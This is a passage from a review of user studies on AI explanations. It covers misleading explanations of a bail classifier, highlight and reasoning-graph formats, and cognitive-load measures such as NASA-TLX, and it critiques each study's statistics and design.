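The errors in these experiments were ordinary mistakes about food. In *How do I fool you?*, published a year earlier, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) showed how someone could use an explanation to hide a serious fault. They asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant should count in a bail decision. The students most wanted a classifier to leave out race and gender, and to use previous jail terms and missed court dates.

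The researchers then built a classifier that did the reverse, using race and gender but neither of the facts the students wanted. They also wrote three explanations of it, each a set of if-then rules. Each of 41 students saw either the classifier's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the classifier enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust the classifier |
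|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four facts | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Explanation with none of them | No | No | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted facts | No | Yes | 88% |

All three explanations gave the same output as the classifier for at least 97% of defendants. This was possible because other facts about a defendant are correlated with race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani call this agreement "fidelity". It is weaker than correctness, because an explanation can match every output and still give the wrong reasons. In the simplest case, two features always have equal values, and the classifier outputs yes whenever the second is above zero. A rule that uses only the first feature then always agrees with the classifier but misstates which feature the classifier uses.

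With about ten students per group, the percentages are imprecise, but a gap between 9% and 88% is very unlikely to be due to chance. The study measured what law students said they would do, not actual decisions by lay people. The researchers also designed the explanations to mislead, so the result shows that explanations can mislead people, but not how often they do. Only one of another six students trusted the classifier when they could explore its behaviour by asking for different explanations, for instance how its predictions varied by race.

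### Highlights by people and machines

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, compared each participant's ratings with that person's decisions, a comparison that Buçinca's averages do not provide. Their 136 participants read short passages, each with a question and an answer, and judged whether the answer was right. Half the answers were wrong. Some participants saw words that other people had highlighted to explain the answer. Others saw a written explanation, highlights from one of two machine methods, or no explanation. The team told everyone that all the explanations came from an AI.

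People rated the human highlights as more helpful than the machine ones, by 1.2 points on a five-point scale in the case of integrated gradients, a method that scores each word's contribution to the output. Yet they judged 81% of the answers correctly with integrated gradients, 79% without highlights and 72% with human highlights, though these differences were not statistically significant. Each group had only about 15 people, and Pafla and colleagues say the study was too small to detect or rule out small effects. The large advantage in helpfulness ratings did not come with better decisions, but the study is not good evidence that machine highlights were better.

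The written explanations gave a similar result. People trusted the AI more when they saw sentences taken from the passage than when they saw explanations by ChatGPT, but each group made 81 correct judgements out of 120.

Participants who gave higher ratings tended to score lower. The correlation with accuracy was −.38 for trust in the AI, −.26 for helpfulness and −.25 for satisfaction. The study's design partly explains this. Participants accepted 95% of the right answers, so their scores differed mainly on the wrong ones, where a suspicious person had an advantage. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the same suspicion could have lowered a person's score. The correlations show that trust hurts when an AI is wrong half the time, but not that people who like an explanation generally make worse decisions.

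### Graphs and text for a language model's reasoning

The better explanation format can depend on the task, and people can rate the worse format higher in each task. In *GRAPHIONALE*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 15 puzzles each to 223 people recruited through Prolific, and analysed the 204 who passed the attention checks. In the verbal task, people solved logic puzzles, such as working out from a list of sightings when someone could have gone to the park. In the visual task, they chose the picture that completed a pattern. After answering, they read a language model's reasoning and could change their answer.

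Half the groups saw the reasoning as text with headings and bullet points. The others saw the same steps as a graph, with short labels in boxes and lines showing which steps supported or opposed each other. The reasoning led to a wrong answer for five of the 15 puzzles. The table shows how the graph groups differed from the text groups. Ratings are on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Verbal task | Visual task |
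|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | −14.4 points | No significant difference |
| Correct answers rejected | No significant difference | +18.6 points |
| The AI's errors corrected | +12.7 points | −23.3 points |
| Satisfaction | −0.76 | +0.74 |
| Task load | +0.53 | +0.94 |

In the verbal task, people with graphs used the reasoning better but were less satisfied. The visual task showed the reverse, and in that task people with graphs also found the reasoning more helpful and engaging. The benefit in the verbal task came entirely from hard puzzles, where people with graphs accepted wrong answers 19.9 percentage points less often. On those puzzles, the share of all answers they rightly accepted or rejected rose by only 5.7 points, which was not quite significant. As with the meals, averaging over right and wrong answers made the effect on wrong answers look much smaller.

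Wang and colleagues conclude that people did not prefer the better format, but each person saw only one format, so nobody compared them. Someone who disliked the graph might have liked the text even less. The team also tested nine ratings in each task, and most of the significant results would not remain significant after a strict correction for that many tests. The evidence for the reversal in satisfaction is stronger than the evidence for either effect alone, because the two effects differ by 1.5 points, more than three times the standard error implied by their p-values.

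In the visual task, people with the graph rejected more correct answers but did not accept significantly more wrong ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that people struggled to connect the abstract boxes with the shapes in the picture, and participants asked for highlights on the pictures themselves. The team also suggests that the graph gave people a false sense of understanding and so made flawed reasoning more credible, pointing out that they spent less time per puzzle than people with text (28.2 seconds against 36.7). The first explanation fits the results better, because people should have accepted more wrong answers if the graph had made bad reasoning more convincing.

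The task load ratings are harder to explain if people just prefer whatever takes less effort. People found the graph more demanding in both tasks, but they were more satisfied with it when solving visual puzzles and less satisfied with it in the other task.

The errors in the study may also have been unusually easy to find. The team produced them by having GPT-5.4 argue for answers the team knew were wrong. In a larger set of such arguments, they found false or problematic evidence in 43% and faulty conclusions in half. Mistakes a model makes on its own could be subtler, and a graph might not expose them equally well.

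### Why people may mark down a revealing explanation

People could rate an explanation lower because it helped them notice the AI's mistakes, even though that is its purpose. One participant who solved verbal puzzles with the graph wrote that after finding an error, "I didn't trust the AI to give me a correct answer". About 23% of the people who used graphs for verbal puzzles linked their confidence in the design to the accuracy of the AI's reasoning, compared with 6% of those who used graphs for visual puzzles.

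The other studies are consistent with this. Buçinca's participants caught more errors when the AI gave examples, and they trusted that AI less. Pafla's participants rated explanations of wrong answers as less helpful and lower in quality, and the answer's correctness affected these ratings more than the type of explanation did. The law students who saw the bail classifier's real rules were right not to trust it. But none of these studies tested whether noticing an error makes people rate an explanation lower. The explanations for the meals and puzzles also differed in how much effort they took.

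Researchers could test this by asking for ratings after each piece of advice and comparing the ratings of people who noticed an error with those of people who missed it. They could also tell participants how many good decisions they had made with each explanation before asking which they preferred. Pafla's participants never learned which of their judgements were right, so they could not tell whether the highlights they found helpful had improved those judgements.

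## Asking people how much effort an explanation took

Buçinca and colleagues could have tested their idea about mental effort by asking participants how hard they had thought about their decisions. This question takes seconds to answer and needs no equipment, but interpreting the answers is harder.

### A single question about effort

In 1992, the educational psychologist Fred Paas had students rate how much mental effort they had put into statistics problems. His scale has nine points, from "very, very low mental effort" to "very, very high mental effort". Participants can fill it in after every problem, so researchers can see whether effort falls as the material becomes familiar.

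Difficulty depends on what the task demands, while effort is what the person puts in. Someone who finds a SHAP chart hopeless and gives up after a glance may call it extremely difficult but truthfully report very little effort. Researchers can easily misread such answers if they ask about difficulty and write about effort, or the reverse.

### The NASA Task Load Index

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland published in 1988, splits workload into six ratings from 0 to 100. In the original procedure, people also compare all 15 pairs of scales and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. A scale's weight is the number of times they picked it. The table shows invented answers from someone who has just judged a series of loan requests with the help of explanations.

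| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand (time pressure) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Performance | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| Effort | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | 260 | 15 | 810 |

Her weighted score is 810/15 = 54.0. Many researchers skip the 15 comparisons and average the six ratings, which would give her a raw index of 260/6 = 43.3. The raw index is lower mainly because physical demand counts for a sixth of it, even though she thought it irrelevant.

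The raw index is therefore rather insensitive to changes in effort on screen tasks. If a better explanation cut this person's mental demand by 12 points and changed nothing else, her weighted score would fall by 4 points and her raw index by 2. Researchers interested in mental effort often report the mental demand rating separately, or use only that item and one or two others.

The performance scale is easy to misread because it runs from perfect to failure, so a high rating means that the person thinks she did badly. The index therefore reflects how well people think they did as well as how hard they had to think. If two people find a task equally demanding but only one believes she failed, she will get the higher workload score.

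### Questionnaires that separate the kinds of load

Leppink and others published a questionnaire in 2013 that tries to measure the three kinds of load separately, which the NASA-TLX does not do. People rate ten statements from 0 to 10. Three are about how complex the content was (intrinsic load), three are about unclear or ineffective instructions (extraneous load), and four are about how much the activity improved the person's understanding (germane load).

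Leppink's team wrote the statements for statistics teaching, and the statements don't transfer easily to explanations of AI systems. Students know from the course which topics they should learn. But a participant confused by a heat map may not know whether the network's reasoning is complicated or the map is badly drawn, so she can't reliably say how much of the difficulty comes from the content and how much from the presentation.

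The statements about germane load are a bigger problem, because people who agree that an activity improved their understanding are only rating their perceived understanding. Chromik's participants overrated their understanding of a loan system, so they would presumably have reported high germane load too.

### Combining effort with test results

An effort rating is more informative alongside a test score. In 1993, Paas and van Merrienboer proposed a formula for combining the two:

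E = (zP − zM) / √2

Here zP is performance and zM is mental effort, both standardised by subtracting the study's average and dividing by its standard deviation. E is positive if people did better than their effort would suggest and negative if they did worse. On a graph of standardised performance against standardised effort, E is the distance from the line where the two are equal, which is why the formula includes √2.

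Suppose a study compares word weights, detailed rules and a placebic text. The average test score is 14 out of 20 with a standard deviation of 4, and the average effort on Paas's scale is 5 with a standard deviation of 2.

| Explanation | Test score | Effort | zP | zM | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word weights | 15 | 4.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.35 |
| Placebic text | 11 | 3.5 | −0.75 | −0.75 | 0.00 |
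| Detailed rules | 16 | 7.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.35 |

The detailed rules taught people the most but have the lowest efficiency, below a text that taught them nothing, because the formula weights one standard deviation of effort and one of performance equally. That may be reasonable for a film recommender, but a hospital would probably accept more effort in exchange for fewer mistakes. Efficiency also depends on which explanations are in the study. With groups of equal size, the values always average zero, just as win rates in a forced choice always average 50%, so adding a very poor explanation makes all the others look more efficient.

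The result also depends on when researchers ask about effort. Asking about effort while people read the explanations measures how hard it is to learn from them, while asking about effort during a later test, when the explanations are gone, measures how easily people can use what they learned. The rules in this example might take a lot of effort to read and very little to apply.

### An early comparison of explanation types

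*Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load* (Herm, 2023) searched five research databases for work on explanations and cognitive load. Only 17 of the 2,814 results were relevant, and 12 of those discussed cognitive load without measuring it. The other five mostly compared a single explanation method with no explanation, often on simplified tasks.

Herm then ran his own study with 271 prospective physicians, using X-rays from COVID-19 cases. He compared five types of explanation: descriptions of how the model works overall, counterfactuals, examples, feature attributions, and accounts of why the model did not give a different output.

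Herm measured mental effort, task performance and the time people took. Explanations could increase effort by giving people more to read, or reduce it by saving them from searching the image themselves. Herm predicted that any explanation would reduce effort compared with none. He also predicted that people who reported less effort would perform better and finish sooner.

The type of explanation strongly affected all three measures. When Herm combined them into a single score for mental efficiency, local explanations, which account for a single output, ranked best, ahead of global ones, which describe the model's general behaviour. This evidence is useful because the participants had some relevant knowledge and the task resembled real work. But the ranking depends partly on how Herm sorted the explanations. He counted examples as global, while Jeyakumar's team used them to explain individual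 outputs.

The predicted link between effort and performance is also hard to interpret. A student who is already good at reading X-rays will probably report less effort, make fewer mistakes and finish sooner, whichever explanation she sees. Effort and performance can therefore be correlated across students even if easier explanations would not improve anyone's diagnoses.

### Cooking eggs with and without explanations

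In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) studied Bayesian optimisation, which engineers use to tune industrial equipment. The method searches for good machine settings by trying some, estimating how settings affect the result, and choosing what to try next. To make the problem accessible to lay people, the team invented a machine for soft-boiling eggs with six settings, such as the egg's mass and the altitude.

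The AI recommended settings that were slightly wrong, and participants had up to five attempts per egg to correct them. After each attempt, they learned whether the egg was undercooked, overcooked or perfect. The 213 participants, recruited through Prolific, first cooked three eggs without explanations. They then cooked three different eggs with a bar chart, a rule or a sentence showing which settings to change and which to leave alone. The rule and the sentence also gave a range for each setting that needed changing.

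People cooked 29% of the eggs perfectly without explanations and 54% with them. The table shows their average workload ratings after each set of three eggs. The last row is recalculated from the published averages.

| Rating (0 to 100) | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 64.8 | 58.6 |
| Physical demand | 22.1 | 22.5 |
| Temporal demand | 31.0 | 29.5 |
| Performance (higher means better) | 37.4 | 54.4 |
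| Effort | 64.3 | 57.7 |
| Frustration | 49.3 | 41.6 |
| Raw index, as published | 44.8 | 44.1 |
| Raw index, with performance reversed | 49.0 | 42.6 |

Mental demand fell significantly with all three formats, by 4.7 points with rules, 6.4 with the chart and 7.5 with sentences. The raw index barely changed, and Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that explanations did not add to people's task load.

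The index seems to have stayed flat because of a scoring error. In this study, a high performance rating meant that people thought they had done well, but the published index is the plain average of all six ratings. Feeling more successful therefore counted as extra workload, which offset the falls in mental demand, effort and frustration. With the performance rating reversed, the index drops by 6.4 points instead of 0.7, which would make the result more favourable to explanations.

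It is less clear that the explanations caused the fall in mental demand. Everyone cooked without explanations first, so by the second set they had practised with the sliders, the feedback and unfamiliar terms such as the yolk-to-white ratio. Chakraborty and colleagues gave each egg different values so that people couldn't reuse their settings, but people could still get used to the machine. Practice alone seems unlikely to have nearly doubled the success rate, since the explanations told people which settings to change, but it could easily account for some of the six-point fall in mental demand. A fourth group that cooked all six eggs without explanations would have shown how much of the fall came from practice.

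The paper's title also claims more than the study can support. The three formats did not differ significantly in mental demand. But with 71 people per format and standard deviations of 26 to 30 points, the margin of error for a difference between two formats is about nine points, so the study could have missed a noticeable difference.

### Loan applications and a confident AI

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, avoided the problem of practice by showing each person only one version. Their 288 participants, in six groups, decided whether to accept or reject loan requests. One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its general accuracy. The other four groups saw the same information plus one kind of explanation: similar applications, SHAP values, an Anchor rule or counterfactuals. Everyone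 practised on eight requests with feedback and then judged eight more without it.

After each request, people rated the task's difficulty on a seven-point scale. Cau and Spano call this cognitive load, though strictly people rated only difficulty. Ratings were 0.41 points lower when the AI's confidence was high than when it was low, a highly significant difference. People also followed the AI's predictions more often when its confidence was high.

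Cau and Spano attribute the lower ratings to the confidence figure, but the high-confidence loan requests may just have been easier to judge. An AI tends to be confident about clear-cut cases, and people may find those cases clear-cut too. Everyone also saw the same eight requests, four high-confidence and four low-confidence, so one unusually confusing request could have had a large effect. The group with no AI never saw a confidence figure, so if they also found the high-confidence requests easier, the requests must have differed in difficulty.

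In a further, unplanned analysis, Cau and Spano found an interaction of −0.48 points in the ratings between counterfactuals and correct predictions (p = .0009). The difference in ratings between correct and incorrect predictions therefore depended on whether people saw counterfactuals, but this does not mean that people who saw them found the requests easier overall.

People rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than SHAP values, even though counterfactuals were the only kind of explanation linked to lower decision difficulty. These results are compatible because one question was about the explanation and the other was about the decision. A person can find three altered loan applications confusing and still find the decision easy, perhaps because the altered versions made her more confident in the AI's answer.

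The team also expected people with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy demanding mental work, to report less load when they had explanations. But among the 192 people who saw explanations, those with a higher need for cognition gave almost the same ratings as those with a lower one (a difference of 0.08 points, p = .47).

### Reading a language model's reasoning

The largest differences come from a study in which participants did little except read explanations. Some language models write out a long chain of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared four versions of such reasoning for questions about which facts in a person's life were true at the same time:

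- the original traces written by the model DeepSeek R1
- summaries of those traces in under 100 words
- explanations that another model wrote afterwards from the R1 traces
- traces that a program assembled from the relevant facts, so that they were correct by construction

Groups of 25 people recruited through Prolific each read five examples of one version, with the question and the model's answer. At the end, they answered three of the NASA questions on a five-point scale.

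| Rating (1 to 5) | R1 traces | Summaries | Later explanations | Program's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

R1's traces and the program's differed by more than two points in mental demand, a significant gap (p = .00036). Small models trained on R1's traces gave the most correct answers in three out of four cases. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the best text for training a model is not necessarily the text users should read.

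The general pattern is believable, since R1's traces tend to be long and wordy, but the exact numbers should be treated with caution. The paper calls them medians, but the median of 25 ratings on this scale would be a whole number, so they are probably averages. The paper also reports that R1's traces were not significantly more demanding than the summaries (p = .055) or the later explanations (p = .21). Averages 1.7 points apart on a five-point scale should produce a p-value much smaller than .21, even with groups of 25, so either the ratings or the tests probably contain a mistake.

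Even the simpler texts ranked differently depending on the question. People rated the program's traces lowest for mental demand, but said they worked harder with them (2.86) than with the summaries (2.39) or the later explanations (2.17). Bhambri and colleagues asked these questions only once, at the end, and did not test what readers had understood. People might have found the summaries easy because they were clear, or because they left out steps that would have needed checking.

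### Studies of professionals

The few studies of specialists have mostly found little change in workload. *You Know Why, but Still Rely* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2026) studied 139 people with cybersecurity knowledge who decided whether to block malicious internet domains. Explanations did not increase perceived task load or improve performance, and participants trusted the AI less after using it with explanations. Participants' comments suggest that they applied their own criteria, so the explanations may have had little effect on how they worked.

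Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 28 clinicians diagnose breast cancer from ultrasound images. The clinicians first worked alone. The AI then gave them a diagnosis, and in later stages added probabilities, the suspected location of the tumour, and finally areas of high and low confidence within that location. None of these additions significantly changed mental demand compared with the AI's diagnosis alone. Stress rose by 0.39 points when the AI began to mark the tumour's location (p = .015), but this was one of six comparisons and would not be significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. All the clinicians also went through the stages in the same order, so fatigue and practice could have affected the ratings.

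### Why the results conflict

The participants in these studies were often rating different things. For Bhambri's participants, the explanation was nearly the whole task, so a wordy one made the task harder. People cooking eggs also had to adjust settings, and people judging loans had to weigh eleven facts about an applicant. Questions such as "How mentally demanding was the task?" cover all of that work, so an explanation's effect is hard to see if it adds or removes only a small part of the effort.

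This means that studies need many participants to detect differences between explanations. Suppose one explanation adds 3 points to a mental demand rating of about 60, and ratings vary between people with a standard deviation of 25 points, roughly as they did in the egg study. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need about 1,100 people per group. They would need only 44 per group for a difference of 15 points. By the same calculation, a study with 70 people per group can reliably detect only differences of 12 points or more. When researchers report that explanations did not increase workload, they have often ruled out only a large increase.

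Researchers can reduce this problem by asking about the explanation itself, as Buçinca and colleagues did when they asked how demanding it was to understand each AI. But people who saw no explanation can't answer such a question, so researchers can use it to compare two explanations but not to find out whether either takes more effort than having none.

Each person can instead rate both versions, which removes differences in how people use the scale, but then the order matters. Both the egg study and the breast cancer study gave everyone the conditions in a fixed order, so practice or tiredness could explain any difference in ratings. If half the participants had started with explanations, the researchers could have compared ratings at the same stage of practice. Even then, people who started with explanations may remember what they learned after the explanations are removed.

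People's success can also affect their ratings. Participants in the egg study needed fewer attempts and produced more perfect eggs when they had explanations. They may have rated the task as less demanding with explanations because they did less work or felt good about the outcome, rather than because the explanations were easy to process. Researchers could check this by comparing ratings among people who had equal success with and without explanations, although such people might differ in other ways.

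Finally, people can save effort by ignoring an explanation. Someone who accepts the AI's recommendation without reading further will truthfully report that the task was easy. Some people may have done this in Cau and Spano's study, where difficulty ratings fell and reliance on the AI rose for high-confidence recommendations, although two of the four were wrong. But people may instead have examined the clear-cut requests properly and agreed with the AI, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

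### What a low score can mean

A low score means little by itself, because there is no general threshold above which an explanation is too demanding. A raw index of 43 might be low for tuning a machine and high for reading a sentence about a film. A score is useful when compared with scores for the same task with a different explanation, or with none.

A lower score in such a comparison probably means that people found the task less of a burden. This matters for systems that people use all day, because they may stop reading explanations that tire them. The scores also help designers find obvious problems. A developer who sees ratings like those for R1's traces has good reason to show users something shorter, even before testing whether the shorter version teaches them as much.

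A low effort score doesn't show that people read the explanation, understood it or made better decisions because of it, or that the explanation is correct. Some people may report low effort because they already knew the answer.

Researchers can rule out some of these possibilities by adding a group that reads placebic text of the same length. If the real explanation takes no more effort than the placebic text but leads to better test results, its low effort score is an advantage. If effort ratings and test results are similar for both, participants probably ignored both or learned nothing from either. If the real explanation takes more effort and leads to better results, whether to use it depends on how serious a mistake would be and how many explanations people will have to read.

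## Response time and errors as measures of load

Researchers can also measure load without asking people about it. They make an explanation more complex in one controlled way, give people a task that depends on it, and record how long they take and how many mistakes they make. If people need 30 seconds with a two-line rule and 40 seconds with a ten-line rule, and nothing else differs, the extra lines added 10 seconds.

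The task has to depend on the explanation, because a confusing explanation that everyone skipped would look quick and easy.

### Rules about what aliens eat

A team from Harvard and Google used this design in two rounds of experiments on Mechanical Turk. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues recruited 600 people for *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), and Lage, Chen and colleagues recruited 900 for *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019). Both studies used decision sets, collections of if-then rules that can be the AI system itself or an approximation of a more complicated one.

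Developers can keep a decision set simple by penalising complexity during training, but a very simple set may predict badly. The team therefore wanted to know which kinds of complexity slow people down most, so that developers could penalise only those.

Participants read that an AI system had studied aliens and worked out their food preferences or the medicines that suited them. Nobody knows anything about alien diets, and every question involved a different alien, so people could answer only from the rules. The researchers wrote the rules by hand. This invented set is in their style:

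- coughing or checking the news → windy
- laughing and raining → dairy or vegetables
- weekend and windy → fruit and grains

Suppose the observations are "weekend", "raining" and "coughing". Coughing counts as "windy", so the third line applies and the alien wants fruit and grains. A dictionary on the screen showed which foods belonged to each group.

| Part | Count in this set |
|---|---|
| Lines, leaving out definitions | 2 |
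| Terms in each line's output | 2 |
| Newly defined concepts | 1 ("windy") |
| Appearances of each observation | 1 |

Lage's participants did three tasks with such sets:

- Simulation: choose foods that would satisfy the alien. Any fruit with any grain is correct.
- Verification: say whether a suggested meal, such as an apple with rice, would satisfy the alien. Here it would.
- Counterfactual: say whether that answer would change if one observation were different. If "laughing" replaced "weekend", the second line would apply instead, and the apple and rice would no longer satisfy the alien.

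Narayanan's participants did only verification. In both studies, each person took part in one experiment, which varied one kind of complexity for either food or medicine. The 2019 experiments used these levels:

- Length: 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each output
- New concepts: 1, 3 or 5, either defined on lines of their own or written out in full wherever they applied
- Repeated terms: each observation appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times

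The team told people to put accuracy first and speed second. They analysed only people who answered every question correctly in at least one of two practice rounds, and dropped a few who spent many minutes on a single question. This left 452 people in 2018 and 367 in 2019. These exclusions removed 59% of the second study's participants, so its results describe people who were already fairly good at following logical rules.

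### What each addition cost

The researchers timed people from when a question appeared until they submitted an answer. They used only the times for correct answers and subtracted each person's average so that slow readers would not distort the comparison. The table shows how many seconds each change added. Asterisks mark effects that were not significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

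| Change | 2018, food | 2018, medicine | 2019, food | 2019, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0* | 1.2 |
| One more term in each output | 1.3* | 1.7* | 1.6* | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Writing concepts out instead of defining them | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition | 2.4 | 2.1* | 0.9* | 1.9* |

(The text of the 2019 paper says that length had a significant effect only for food, but its printed p-values show the effect for medicine.)

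Adding one new concept always increased response time more than adding one line. In 2019, increasing the number of new concepts from one to five added about 24 seconds, while increasing the number of lines from two to ten added 8 or 9. Lage and colleagues conclude that developers should worry about new concepts first, then length, and much less about repetition, although developers of decision sets had concentrated on keeping rules from overlapping.

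This ranking is less certain than it looks. In the 2018 experiments on medicine, going from two lines to ten added about 26 seconds to response time, more than the 18 seconds added by going from one concept to five. Lines and concepts also aren't equivalent units. According to the team's technical report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), people had to use every new concept to reach the answer. An extra line might need only a glance, so the comparison is partly between adding a reasoning step and adding text to scan.

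The 2019 team also wrote only one rule set for each combination of levels and used the same logical structures for food and medicine. The similar results for the two topics suggest that the wording made little difference, but they don't show that other rule sets would add the same amount of response time. The time each line added fell by about two thirds between the 2018 and 2019 studies, so a developer can't assume that any of these figures is constant.

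### Why definitions slowed people down

People were 8 to 15 seconds faster when the rules repeated "coughing or checking the news" in full than when they used a defined term such as "windy", although Lage and colleagues had expected definitions to save time. Defining a term adds a line, but each extra line slowed people by only one to four seconds, so this doesn't explain the whole difference. The team suggests that people may prefer working through one long line to jumping between two short ones.

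The idea that definitions should help comes from research on memory. People can remember the letters CIAFBINSA more easily as CIA, FBI and NSA, but only if they already know these abbreviations. A participant who has just learned that coughing means "windy" has to remember this arbitrary link as well as the rule that uses it. Each concept also appeared only twice in the set, including its definition, so people had little chance to benefit from learning it. Lage and colleagues propose testing whether definitions help more when the concepts are familiar or appear more often. Explanations that use concepts to describe an AI system could have the same problem if the concepts are new to the reader.

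### Whether accuracy fell as time rose

In a 2019 study, people took longer on harder rule sets but got about as many answers right. None of the kinds of complexity tested had a significant effect on accuracy.

The 2018 results are less clear. When the task involved medicines, accuracy fell significantly as the rules got longer and rose significantly as the number of new concepts grew. Narayanan and colleagues describe the effects on accuracy as small and label the published figures as logistic regression weights. But the figures are far too precise for a logistic regression on so few answers, and are probably changes in the proportion of correct answers. If so, lengthening the rules from two lines to ten lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, and going from one new concept to five raised it by about 17.

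Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of complexity make people think more slowly and carefully. If new concepts did this, they both increased load and improved answers. Neither trend reappeared in 2019, when the estimates were precise enough to rule out changes that large, at least on average across the three tasks. The benefit from new concepts was therefore probably a chance result or specific to the 2018 rule sets.

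Accuracy may have stayed level because the instructions put it first. People can usually trade speed for accuracy, so participants could take extra time over harder questions. When the team set time limits in pilot studies, accuracy was much lower because people guessed as time ran out rather than leave a question unanswered. A complex explanation might therefore slow a patient reader by 20 seconds but lead a hurried reader to make several mistakes. The 2019 results don't show that people in a busy workplace would stay as accurate when explanations are more complex.

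Counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and people answered them significantly less accurately in five of the six experiments. People probably had to work out the original answer first and then repeat the process with the changed observation. Lage and colleagues suggest that future studies could save money by using only the simulation task, because complexity affected response time similarly across tasks.

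### Did people notice the difficulty?

After each question in the 2019 study, people rated how hard the rules had been to use, from 1 to 5. These ratings mostly rose and fell with response time. Going from one new concept to five raised the ratings by 0.7 to 1.0 points, and going from two lines to ten raised them by 0.4.

This agreement is more encouraging for self-reports than their poor record at measuring understanding, but Lage and colleagues warn that it may partly come from how Mechanical Turk pays people. Everyone got $3 for a study that took 19 minutes on average, so anyone who finished in half that time earned twice as much per hour. People may have disliked slow questions for lowering their hourly pay, not for straining their working memory. The technical report proposes asking people to rate the same rule sets with no task to do and no reason to hurry.

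### Estimating load from a chart

In *COGAM* (2020), Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues tried to estimate an explanation's load by counting its visual parts. Their participants read charts of models that predict Boston house prices.

The simplest charts showed a sparse linear model, which uses a few features and gives each one a weight. The predicted price always changes by the same amount when a feature increases by one unit, so a single bar can show each feature's effect. A generalised additive model (GAM) gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results, so the price might rise steeply with the number of rooms and then level off. Curves can predict prices more accurately than single weights, but they give people more to read. COGAM combines the two, using curves for some features and bars for others, and leaves out features that matter little.

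Abdul and colleagues divided each curve into visual chunks at the points where it changes from rising to falling or the reverse. A curve with three such turning points has four chunks. Their estimate of load is

load ∝ (chunks in curves) + α × (straight-line graphs) + β × (bars),

where α and β are the loads of a straight-line graph and a bar compared with one chunk of a curve.

To find these values, the team asked 305 people from Mechanical Turk to each study one of 27 versions of the chart, with 4, 8 or 12 features and different mixtures of curves, straight lines and bars. People knew that the chart would disappear before they answered questions, and the team recorded how long they studied it. The logarithm of reading time rose by 0.039 for each chunk, 0.071 for each straight-line graph and 0.048 for each bar. If these are natural logarithms, a bar added about 5% to reading time, a straight-line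 graph about 7%, and an average curve, with 3.4 chunks, about 14%.

The value of α is therefore 0.071/0.039, or about 1.8. The same calculation gives a β of about 1.2, but the paper gives 0.686, which is roughly the load of a bar divided by that of a straight-line graph. This mistake makes bars look easier than they were, since a chart of 12 bars gets a load of 8.2 instead of about 14.8.

The estimate for curves has a more serious problem. Abdul and colleagues' original equation had separate terms for the number of curved graphs (0.385 each) and the number of chunks (−0.073 each). For a fixed number of curves, reading time fell as the number of chunks rose, the opposite of what the theory predicts. They got a positive figure by assuming that every curve had the average number of chunks, which gives 0.385/3.4 − 0.073 ≈ 0.04. The two counts rose together in their charts, so the data can't reliably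 separate their effects. The study supports showing fewer curves, but not the claim that smoothing a curve makes it quicker to read.

*Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024) later examined how the shapes of the curves, including the number of peaks and dips, relate to the load people perceive.

The full equation, which also included people's age and how well they remembered the chart, explained 34% of the variation in the logarithm of reading time. It may help a designer compare the average load of two charts, but it can't predict how long any one person will take to read a chart.

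### Trading load against accuracy

Abdul and colleagues wrote software that searches for charts with a good balance of load and accuracy. It removes the least informative features first, then replaces curves with straight lines where the relationship is closest to linear. After each change, it refits the model and measures how well the model predicts values in unseen data. A developer can then choose from the resulting models.

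Accuracy here means how well the model predicts the true outcome. The chart shows the model itself, whereas a LIME explanation describes a separate model and might misdescribe it. Simplifying the chart changes the model, which could make its predictions worse.

The team tried the search on datasets about houses in Boston, houses in Ames, concrete and wine. On some datasets, simpler charts made predictions less accurate. On others, the software found charts that were about as accurate as the full GAM and had about the same estimated load as the sparse linear model. On the Ames data, the linear model was slightly more accurate than the GAM, so the GAM's curves added load without improving accuracy.

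Abdul and colleagues then tested a favourable example on people. They chose a COGAM chart of Boston house prices with accuracy similar to the GAM's and estimated load similar to the linear model's. Each participant studied one of the three charts, reproduced parts of it from memory, and then saw it again while answering questions about how the price would change if a feature changed. The paper reports 398 participants, but the three groups add up to 381.

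| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading time | Longest with the GAM; similar for COGAM and the linear model |
| Reproducing the chart from memory | Worst with the GAM; similar for COGAM and the linear model |
| Rated mental effort | No significant difference (average 5.8 out of 7) |
| Error in predicted price changes | Smallest with the GAM, larger with COGAM, largest with the linear model |

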